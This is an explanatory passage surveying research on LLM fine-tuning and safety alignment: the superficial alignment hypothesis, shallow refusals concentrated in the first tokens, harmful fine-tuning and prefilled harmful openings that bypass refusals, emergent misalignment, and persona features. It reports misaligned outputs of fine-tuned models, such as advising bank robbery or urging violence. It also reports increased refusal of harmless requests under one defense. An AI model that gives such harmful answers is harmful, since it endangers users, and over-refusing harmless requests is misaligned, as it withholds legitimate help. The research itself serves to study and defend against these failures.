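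It is easier to show that fine-tuning added a fact than a skill, because facts can be dated. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. One asked which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a harder version asked who that artist's father was. They fine-tuned the base model on the events and the answers to the direct questions. Its accuracy on the harder questions rose from 12% to 37%, so fine-tuning had added facts that the model could sometimes combine with facts from pretraining. A copy first trained on older multi-step questions improved from 27% to 55%, a similar gain from a higher start. This earlier training helped more when the prompt included the event, with the copy scoring 71% and the base model 34%. These scores do not capture the rise in wrong answers to unrelated questions that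 Gekhman and colleagues measured.

### Isolating the superficial part

LIMA and its critics inferred how superficial fine-tuning is from how many examples it needed. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part inside the model and measure it. A language model passes the text so far, x, through many layers, which produce a list of internal values f(x). A final layer W then converts those values into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the base model's earlier layers and trained only a correction, ΔW, to its final layer, so that

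(W_base + ΔW) · f_base(x) ≈ W_chat · f_chat(x).

The correction can make the base model favour different words, but it can't change how the earlier layers relate the parts of a question. Chen and colleagues fitted it to the chat model's next-token probabilities rather than outside example answers, which might have added knowledge that the chat model lacked. They counted anything the corrected model could do as superficial. The table gives their results for Llama 2, with the 7-billion-parameter model first and the 13-billion-parameter model second.

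| Test | Base model | Base model with corrected final layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got an answer with the worst harm rating | 66%, 80% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77, 0.85 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 3.7%, 6.6% | 14.0%, 22.6% | 23.0%, 32.4% |
| Answers both truthful and informative | 34%, 23% | 66%, 55% | 68%, 71% |

The final layer alone reproduced all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. Results were similar for Mistral and Qwen models, except that the correction recovered less of the improvement in mathematics (about a quarter for Mistral and three eighths for Qwen).

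In one problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The base model just added the three prices. With the corrected final layer, it worked through the order item by item and got the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The chat model set out the same steps and got the correct total, $694. Working in steps helped the base model get the subtotals right, but the correction didn't supply what it needed to add them correctly.

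The perfect safety scores need caution because a model that refused every request would also score zero on both tests, and because the harmful test requests came from the same collection as those used to fit the correction. The scores do show that the base model's internal values already distinguished these requests well enough for a new final layer to produce safe answers. By contrast, after fine-tuning on LIMA's examples, the smaller Llama 2 model gave answers with the worst harm rating to 84% of the harmful requests, up from 66%. It had probably learnt to answer whatever it was asked, and 13 examples of declining were too few to teach it when to refuse.

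### The shortest program that does the job

By 2025 researchers were measuring superficiality by the number of examples, the number of weights that had to change, or how much a good prompt could achieve without any training. They could disagree without contradicting each other. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all of these on one scale, the length of a computer program. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

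C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T,

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use a pretrained model θ without counting its size.

A program that solved school mathematics problems from scratch would have to contain a good deal of English and arithmetic. If it could use a pretrained model, it might need to contain only a few worked examples to put in the prompt. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, a program must be long without the pretrained model but can be short with it. The difference in length is the amount of information the pretrained model contains about the task.

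Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a compressed prompt, a set of compressed training examples, or a finished set of changes to the model's weights. They used the model to compress the text. A token the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the pretraining loss in different units, so an example the model already predicts well adds very little to the program's length.

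Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems. Adapting Olmo 3 32B with a program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised its score to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as large, at 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better.

That curve accounts for much of the earlier dispute, because the two sides were looking at different target scores. LIMA's supporters were right that a little fine-tuning achieves a lot, and Raghavendra and colleagues were right that the best performance takes much more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to define superficial knowledge as whatever the final layer can express. That layer is the last step of the computation, but it contains a great many weights. When they trained only the final layer of a smaller Olmo 3 model on mathematics,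 the program was long and its accuracy was poor.

The study also compared models before and after ordinary post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best mathematics score. For SmolLM3, a smaller open model, scores kept rising until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference to either model. Post-training had made it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining had already made possible.

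The 6.2 gigabytes is roughly the size of SmolLM3 itself, so the program probably contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model, and a much shorter program may exist. The fall after post-training is also less surprising than it looks, because both models' post-training data included the training problems for this test. No one has a good estimate of the shortest program that works without a pretrained model, so the amount of information pretraining supplies remains unmeasured. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be to count as superficial.

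Other measurements also found that a small change can be enough, but the result depends heavily on the starting model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on school mathematics by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). They report that SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. But the model had already been post-trained, and in another of their evaluations it scored 88.2% on the same test before any further training, so much of the 15-point gain may have come from giving answers in the expected form.

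David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measured how far they could compress a fine-tuning update before it lost more than a tenth of its benefit. The same training data needed different amounts of information in different base models. The ranking of datasets also changed between models, so a dataset that needed relatively little information in one model could need relatively more in another. How much a dataset teaches can therefore only be stated for a particular base model.

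### Little information does not mean unreliable behaviour

The good behaviour that fine-tuning produces can be dependable even if fine-tuning adds little information. If a pretrained model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, a short program could make it act on the distinction every time, just as setting a railway switch takes one bit of information and sends every later train to a different town. Training a model to memorise a telephone directory, by contrast, would add a great deal of information without making its conduct any more dependable.

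In a forum exchange, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a critic of LIMA argued that a small set of good answers can't make a model safe, because the answers are equally consistent with a malicious character who behaves well until some trigger appears. Another participant objected that the hypothesis had never included a guarantee against bad answers. The critic replied that it had included a guarantee of a "sufficiently" tuned model. Zhou and colleagues left that word undefined, but the critic's argument depends little on the size of the set, because a million good answers would also fit the malicious character if none of them contained the trigger.

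The experiments also show that a fine-tuning update containing less information can be more reliable. David and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with correct final answers but reasoning taken from other questions, and its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they severely compressed the update, without retraining, accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than before fine-tuning. Most of the damage came from the strongest components of the update, which compression weakened.

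Chen and colleagues found that a model could lose and largely regain its safe behaviour with little change in its knowledge. Further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised its rate of the most harmful answers from 0% to 96%, but barely changed its score on a broad knowledge test. When they attached a version of the correction they had extracted earlier, the rate fell to 8%. The model's safety was fragile under further training, which is a different weakness from failing to recognise an unfamiliar kind of harmful request.

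Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows that a small training set can improve a model's answers on some kinds of text and worsen them on others. He asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal values could usually tell, but the models made poor use of this information in their own answers. He then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a set of fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages, where it was more inclined to call a message AI-written if a person had written it than if an AI had. The model had learnt to apply a distinction that works for news but is reversed among chat messages.

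## Why safety training changes mostly the first few words

Chatbots trained to decline harmful requests tend to do so in very predictable words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to two small open chat models. Meta's Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time, and Google's Gemma opened with "I am unable" 97% of the time. The base versions of these models, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the requests. But when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model continue, the rates fell to 2% and 1%.

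The base models had already learned in pretraining that someone who starts by refusing usually continues to refuse. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its visible effect by changing only the first few words of an answer, and Qi and colleagues found signs that it had largely done so. This claim is about where in an answer the change occurs, whereas the superficial alignment hypothesis is not.

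### Locating the change

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which RLHF uses to penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, also lets researchers see where it moved. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum. The divergence between the chat model and its base model splits up in the same way, by what mathematicians call the chain rule:

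KL(π_chat ‖ π_base) = Σₜ E[dₜ], where dₜ = KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)).

Here x is the request, dₜ is the difference between the two models' predictions for token t, and E averages over the answers that the chat model writes. Suppose the base model opens with a refusal 2% of the time and the chat model 98% of the time. If we count only whether the model refuses, the opening contributes about 3.7 nats (the natural-logarithm units of the training loss). If the base model then continues the refusal with probability 0.95 and the chat model with 0.97, the next token contributes only about 0.005 nats.

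Qi and colleagues calculated dₜ along harmful answers that another model had written. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The later values show that a chat model already part-way through a harmful answer would predict nearly the same next words as its base model. The measured values are not the terms of the sum above, because the chat models would hardly ever write these answers themselves.

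Ordinary testing can easily miss that safety training has changed mostly a model's first few words. If a model starts to comply with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts and then finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time, it gives a harmful answer in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, almost entirely because it so rarely starts to comply. If something gets the model past its usual first words, little is left to stop it, so a shallow refusal is easier to undo than one the model can return to later in its answer.

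### Why the later words change so little

The loss in SFT is also a sum over tokens. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal probability 0.02, the loss there is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9 nats. If it then gives each later token of the refusal probability 0.95, the loss is only about 0.05 nats per token. Training raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, so the increase is proportional to 0.98 at the first token and 0.05 at each later one.

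The small losses on later tokens can still add up to more than the loss on the first. One of Llama 2's refusals ran to 325 tokens, and at 0.05 nats each, the last 324 would contribute about four times as much loss as the first. But training on those tokens teaches the model how to word a refusal it has already begun, not how to stop in the middle of a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of training examples in which a model starts a harmful answer and then refuses. People who write example answers don't begin to explain how to break into a house and then refuse, so the model has no such text to imitate during SFT. In RLHF, a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

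Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn the argument about confidence into a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. An autoregressive model predicts each token from those before it. They define such a model as having "autoregressive consistency" on a set of texts if, for every text and any ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model always gives the text's next token a probability above 1 − ε. Once the model has read enough of a text, it predicts the rest with near certainty. Lyu and colleagues assume that the base model has this property on the data used in safety training, for both refusals and harmful answers.

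When one token has nearly all the probability, a small change to the model's scores hardly changes the probabilities. Under the assumption, a standard measure of this sensitivity stays below √(2ε) at late positions. Lyu and colleagues show that early tokens therefore supply most of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the model, in both SFT and DPO. After a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps, the model's late predictions remain within a chosen distance of the base model's. The limit on step size matters because it also caps how far training can move the model in total.

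The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value the loss is 0.69 nats per token instead of 0.05, and the bound √(2ε) equals 1, which is uninformative because the sensitivity can't exceed 1 anyway. Lyu and colleagues say their measurements support a "soft" version of the assumption, since many wordings of a refusal mean the same thing and share the probability between them. That is reasonable, but the theorem concerns exact tokens. It describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't prove that safety training in real models has to be shallow.

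Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when an answer's harmfulness is settled. He proves that the gradient at each position equals the covariance between the harm expected from there on and the direction that would make the chosen token more likely. After a firm refusal, the expected harm is close to zero whatever the next word is, so the gradient is also close to zero. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, suggest another explanation, that the training signal weakens along the answer and only partly changes the model's preferences later in the answer.

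These explanations are compatible, but they don't all suggest the same remedy. If the only problem is that safety training data never includes half-written harmful answers, adding some should help a good deal, and experiments with deeper training suggest that it does.

### Refusing is only one part of safety

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cautions against concluding that a chat model's safety is just a filter in front of an unchanged base model. Researchers have changed how particular models refuse requests by altering the internal components that control refusal. This suggests that some refusal behaviour is separable from the rest of the model, but it doesn't show that safety as a whole is an add-on. The survey also limits the early-token finding to the models and settings that Qi and colleagues tested.

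Lyu and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness at the position of the user's instruction and refusal separately, at the position just after it. A model might therefore recognise harm well but act on that recognition only at the start of its answer.

### The pull back towards pretraining

Developers often fine-tune a chat model again for a new purpose, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Part of the reason is that further fine-tuning can reverse the changes safety training made to the first few tokens. A chat model that nearly always opens with a refusal has a very high loss on the opening of any harmful example that starts differently, and Qi and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning changed the first few tokens most.

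In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general cause they call elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretraining behaviour when trained further. They measure a model's fit to a dataset by how far the model can compress the text. According to their theorem, if a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. With 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

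Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiffer spring, which corresponds to the larger dataset, stretches less. However, the theorem assumes the model is fitted to all the datasets at once, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

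Their experiments are therefore more informative about real models. In one, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained each version on the others' answers. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when a later version was trained on an earlier version's answers than the other way round, though on safety data the gap was sometimes tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case). The two directions used different answers, so some of the gap may arise only because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

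In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but got worse faster at first, before the decline slowed. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The models in this experiment had at most 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the trend continues in larger ones.

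Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) argue in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that a pull towards pretraining can't fully explain how fine-tuned models respond to further training. They fine-tuned models towards some behaviour, trained them back to roughly their original score, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the models relearnt the behaviour, even though they started the final stage with matching scores. If the second stage had simply returned the models to their original state, the length of the first should have made no difference.

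A model may quickly regain safe behaviour it has lost, but it may also quickly relapse into bad behaviour that developers seem to have corrected. Huang and colleagues also found that safety training on varied examples produced higher safety scores and wore off more slowly than training on near-identical refusals. Their theory covers only SFT on limited data, and they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

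Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a model's answers preserves much of its refusal behaviour. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on summaries of conversations, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they added a strong penalty for changing the predictions of the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model summarised almost as well (50.1 against 51.7 on a standard score). The penalty reduced performance more in mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without. Gemma lost hardly any safety in the same harmless fine-tuning, with or without the penalty.

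### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues also tried to make the refusals deeper. They wrote 256 training examples in which the answer starts to comply with a harmful request, breaks off, and refuses. Half of the time they left out the harmful opening, and otherwise they included up to 100 tokens of it. Annotators wouldn't naturally write such answers, but these examples teach the model what to do after a mistake, much as DAgger teaches a driving model to steer back into its lane. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the original model's own answers to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

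After the new training, Llama 2 differed from the base model much further into harmful answers. When an answer already had a harmful opening, the original Llama 2 continued with harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on the length of the opening. The retrained model did so in 3% to 5%. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It remained vulnerable to deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

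Recovering from a bad start doesn't guarantee recovery later on. Lyu and colleagues found that a model could be well into a refusal and still switch to a harmful answer. Their remedy, adversarial safety alignment, looks for the points along a refusal where the model is most easily diverted. For each point τ it compares the probabilities of a harmful continuation h and a return to refusal r:

Φ(τ) = log p(h | τ) − log p(r | τ).

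The method then picks the point with the highest Φ and trains the model to refuse from there. Lyu and colleagues tried 32 points in each refusal and averaged the log probabilities over the length of each continuation. They compared the method with further training on ordinary refusals and with the recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed. The table gives the share of Llama 2's answers that were harmful, and the ranges cover shorter and longer diversions.

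| Further training | Diverted at the start | Diverted part-way through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst point found | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

Each kind of recovery training worked best on the kind of diversion used in that training. On Gemma 2, the new method did worse than the older one when the diversion came at the start (13.8% to 29.2%, compared with 7.1% to 22.6%). Training on more ordinary refusals gave little protection wherever the diversion came, which fits the view that the training data lacked the right situations.

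Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) moved this practice into pretraining in *Beyond Safe Data*. After every passage of roughly 100 words, they inserted a short label marking it as safe or unsafe, so that the model learnt to check text as it wrote. The 1.7-billion-parameter models they pretrained this way were more robust than conventionally pretrained ones to every kind of attack they tried.

They also built an artificial world of drugs and their effects to test whether removing harmful text would have been enough. A statement that a drug causes heart failure counted as safe, because a patient might need to know it, but telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure counted as harmful. A small model that had never seen the harmful kind of answer learnt to produce it by reversing the safe statements. It did so in 31% of tests that controlled how its answer began, and in 43% after harmless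 fine-tuning. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers but cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%. With the inserted verdicts, the model gave harmful answers in 7.6% of tests before harmless fine-tuning and 2.2% after it, and its accuracy was 75%.

A model can differ from its base model at every token and still answer badly. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, therefore looks for a large divergence throughout the answers to harmful requests and a small one on ordinary tasks. That pattern makes it less likely that the training has disturbed the model's other abilities, but only tests of its answers can show whether the model has become safer.

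Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that the opening controls the rest of the response, and they use this in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. Their model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. One version of the training uses conversations already known to be harmful or harmless and rewards the model for making the right decision, regardless of the reply's content. Most of the change from the original model is in the assessment. Even before this training, forcing the decision to "refuse" produced a safe reply every time.

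They tested the method on conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. Llama 3.1 8B's average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, and Qwen3 8B's from 46.1% to 93.4%, with almost no change in general ability. But the models also refused harmless requests more often. On one test, Llama's rate of such refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% and Qwen's from 15.6% to 56.8%.

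## Which rule a model draws from its examples

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests and then refuses many harmless ones too has drawn a broader rule from its examples than its trainers wanted. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why the examples often can't prevent this. For two rules A and B,

odds of A over B after the examples = odds before × P(examples | A) / P(examples | B).

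*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, all of these doctors specialise in family medicine. An assistant that learns from the choices might conclude that the patient wants family doctors (A) or doctors who explain things (B). Suppose it starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of A, and that both rules give each choice a probability of 0.9. Ten choices together then have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under either rule. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at 7 to 3, and would still be 7 to 3 after ten thousand such choices.

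A single choice of another kind would change the odds. If the patient chooses a surgeon who explains everything over a brusque family doctor, that choice has a probability of 0.9 under B and, say, 0.1 under A. The odds of A to B become 7 to 27, and the probability of B rises from 30% to 79%. Small differences in fit also add up. If one rule gives each choice a probability of 0.91 and the other 0.90, then 500 choices multiply the odds in favour of the first rule by about 250.

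When two rules fit the examples equally well, several things can decide which one a language model draws. In fine-tuning, it depends on which rule training reaches more easily from the starting model. If the examples are only in the prompt, it depends on what the model has already learnt to expect. "Prior" is a convenient name for both influences, although the model doesn't contain a list of rules with probabilities attached.

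### Style against value

Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 cases like the patient's. In one, a user chooses between two AI tools for reviewing contracts. One tool adapts to its user and tries to avoid harming people, while the other keeps to fixed methods and corrects past mistakes. The user always picks the first. A model's prompt contains 5, 20 or 40 such choices, and the model then predicts a choice with the styles swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm keeps to fixed methods and the tool that corrects mistakes adapts to its user. The model is following the value if it predicts the harm-avoiding tool, and the style if it predicts the adaptable one.

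The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all released in 2024 or early 2025. On average, the models followed the value in 30% of their predictions, with individual models ranging from 23% to 40%. Guessing would have given 50%. The average barely changed with more examples, from 31% with the fewest to 30% with 20 or 40. Bayes' theorem predicts this, since every added example fitted both rules.

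The 30% does not directly measure the models' prior, because the prompt asked which option the user was more likely to choose. A model that always considered style the likelier reason, even by only 7 to 3, should have predicted the style-based choice every time. The 30% is also an average, and the rate varied widely between values. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism, another social value in the test, 42%.

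Larger models did no better. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared five pairs of models from the same family, and in three of them the larger model followed the value less often. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average rate at which they followed it only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and their written reasoning often mentioned the styles.

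### Whether following the style is a mistake

When both rules fit the examples, a model that predicts by style hasn't misread them. People do choose tools for their style, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one. Their checks with human participants showed that the descriptions expressed the values clearly. Participants who knew which value a user held predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials, and in another check participants matched options to the right combination of value and style in 98% of 210. But the main results don't include a human score on the test itself, which requires inferring the value from the user's choices, and people might follow the style there too.

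Doubt about which kind of rule to use doesn't explain the 33% under explicit instruction, because the instruction specified the kind of rule. The models still had to work out from a pattern of choices which value was involved, and they seem to have failed at this step. They were highly accurate at applying values that were named for them, as Ashkinaze and colleagues found by giving them the same checks as the human participants.

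All of this concerns learning from examples in a prompt, which doesn't change a model's weights, so the test can't show what fine-tuning on the same choices would do. Style and value also coincide perfectly in the test, whereas in ordinary data they sometimes diverge, and even a few such cases can greatly change the odds that a model draws one rule rather than the other. An assistant booking appointments for the patient could create such a case by asking whether a surgeon who explains things well would be acceptable.

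### Narrow training with wide effects

Fine-tuned models can also make the opposite mistake to the one in that test, generalising far too much from their examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity.

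In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and found it in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions with both correct and incorrect answers. Models fine-tuned on the incorrect answers were misaligned when tested on 44 prompts, while models fine-tuned on the correct ones were not. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o advised a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash.

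The broad misalignment can't be mainly due to fine-tuning undoing the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version.

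Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it gives a model far less information about how to behave badly than thousands of written answers do. They took this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of those examples. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, reproduces the abstract of a later paper by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for species of birds. On other subjects, the model behaved as if it were the 19th century and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they used 90 facts that matched Hitler's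 biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and did not identify him by itself, but the model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

"Use old names for birds" and "write as someone in the 19th century would" both fit the bird examples perfectly. Pretraining text contains many 19th-century writers and very few modern writers whose only old-fashioned usage is their names for birds. The model's prior therefore favours the second rule, although the first is much closer to what the examples show.

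### How much depends on the starting model

If the prior decides, the same examples should affect different models differently, and they do. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. For each kind they calculated

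Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 60%, for instance, gives Δ = 0.5. The average over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to size. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

The two extreme results may exaggerate how much the models differ. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have come from reduced competence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method could adjust only some of its parts. The six models in between still ranged from 0.079 to 0.306.

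Fine-tuning on insecure code, which first produced emergent misalignment, had surprisingly little effect on these models. Their average misalignment rate across all eight models was 0.00 on the eight questions most often used to measure emergent misalignment. The models did change on the wider set of tests, including on discrimination (Δ = 0.18). A single rate also doesn't show what kind of misalignment a model has. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

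*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests the effect of the starting model more cleanly, by fine-tuning copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining on the same insecure code. It reports that some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and that the direction switched repeatedly as pretraining went on. Since the examples were the same each time, the difference must have come from the model.

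In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the prior inside the model. They recorded the model's internal response to each test question before the narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well the fine-tuned model would answer. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Much of the rest depended on the training data, since different datasets made the same model misaligned on different questions.

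Zhang and colleagues also tried five ways of varying the learning rate during fine-tuning, looking for a model that fitted bad financial advice equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. None of them had a meaningful advantage. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution more efficient and stable than the narrow one. This makes sense if "give bad advice" is a simpler change to the model than "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else".

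Some of the effect may come from superficial features of the training data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment from insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also describes models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but most of the quick recovery disappeared when its experiments controlled for answer length. This doesn't overturn the result from Wang and colleagues, but it shows how easily the effect of a superficial feature can be mistaken for a change in a model's character.

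### What sort of character would answer this way

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, training makes the assistant more like whoever would give the training answers. This explains why training on one trait also brings out others that the model learnt to associate with it from human text. A person who hides flaws in other people's code is more likely than most to wish them harm. Someone who uses archaic bird names is likely to live in the 19th century and believe that the United States has 38 states, which is the number the fine-tuned model gave.

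In Bayesian terms, the candidate explanations for the examples are characters instead of rules. A careless programmer and a malicious one might both write insecure code, but if each example is even slightly more likely to come from the malicious one, thousands of examples can make that character overwhelmingly more probable. Fine-tuning is less decisive in practice. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers to only 18% of the standard questions, although a malicious character might also answer most questions normally. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates the model's beliefs about who is speaking.

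Measurements of models' internal activity support the account more directly. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks that activity down into features, each active on only a few kinds of text. They started with 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. A "toxic persona" feature had the largest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues add that in pretraining text this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

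The o3-mini models trained to give wrong answers also mentioned other personas in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona, while the original model more often referred to its role as ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the character existed before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning made it more active. But Wang and colleagues built their autoencoder from pretraining data, so it was best suited to finding features created in pretraining. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability evidence generally has this kind of bias. Other studies they cite found some features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these were less than 1% of the total.

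A model can also learn how its character behaves from statements alone. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. This is hard to explain if models only copy the form of the answers they train on.

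Researchers still disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues distinguish explanations based on a misaligned persona, on the intent or context that the data imply, and on properties of the training process. The evidence for each comes from different models and datasets, so they are hard to compare. They also overlap, since a model could learn a persona easily because pretraining had already linked that persona's traits.

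### Changing what an example implies

If training on a bad example affects a model's other behaviour because of what the example implies about the assistant, changing that implication should limit the effect. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns acting when praised for playing a bully in the school play. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a training method based on this idea in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added an instruction to the training prompts that asked for the unwanted trait, fine-tuned the model on the same answers as before, and removed the instruction for testing.

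In the simplest experiment, the training answers solved mathematics problems in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it learnt to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

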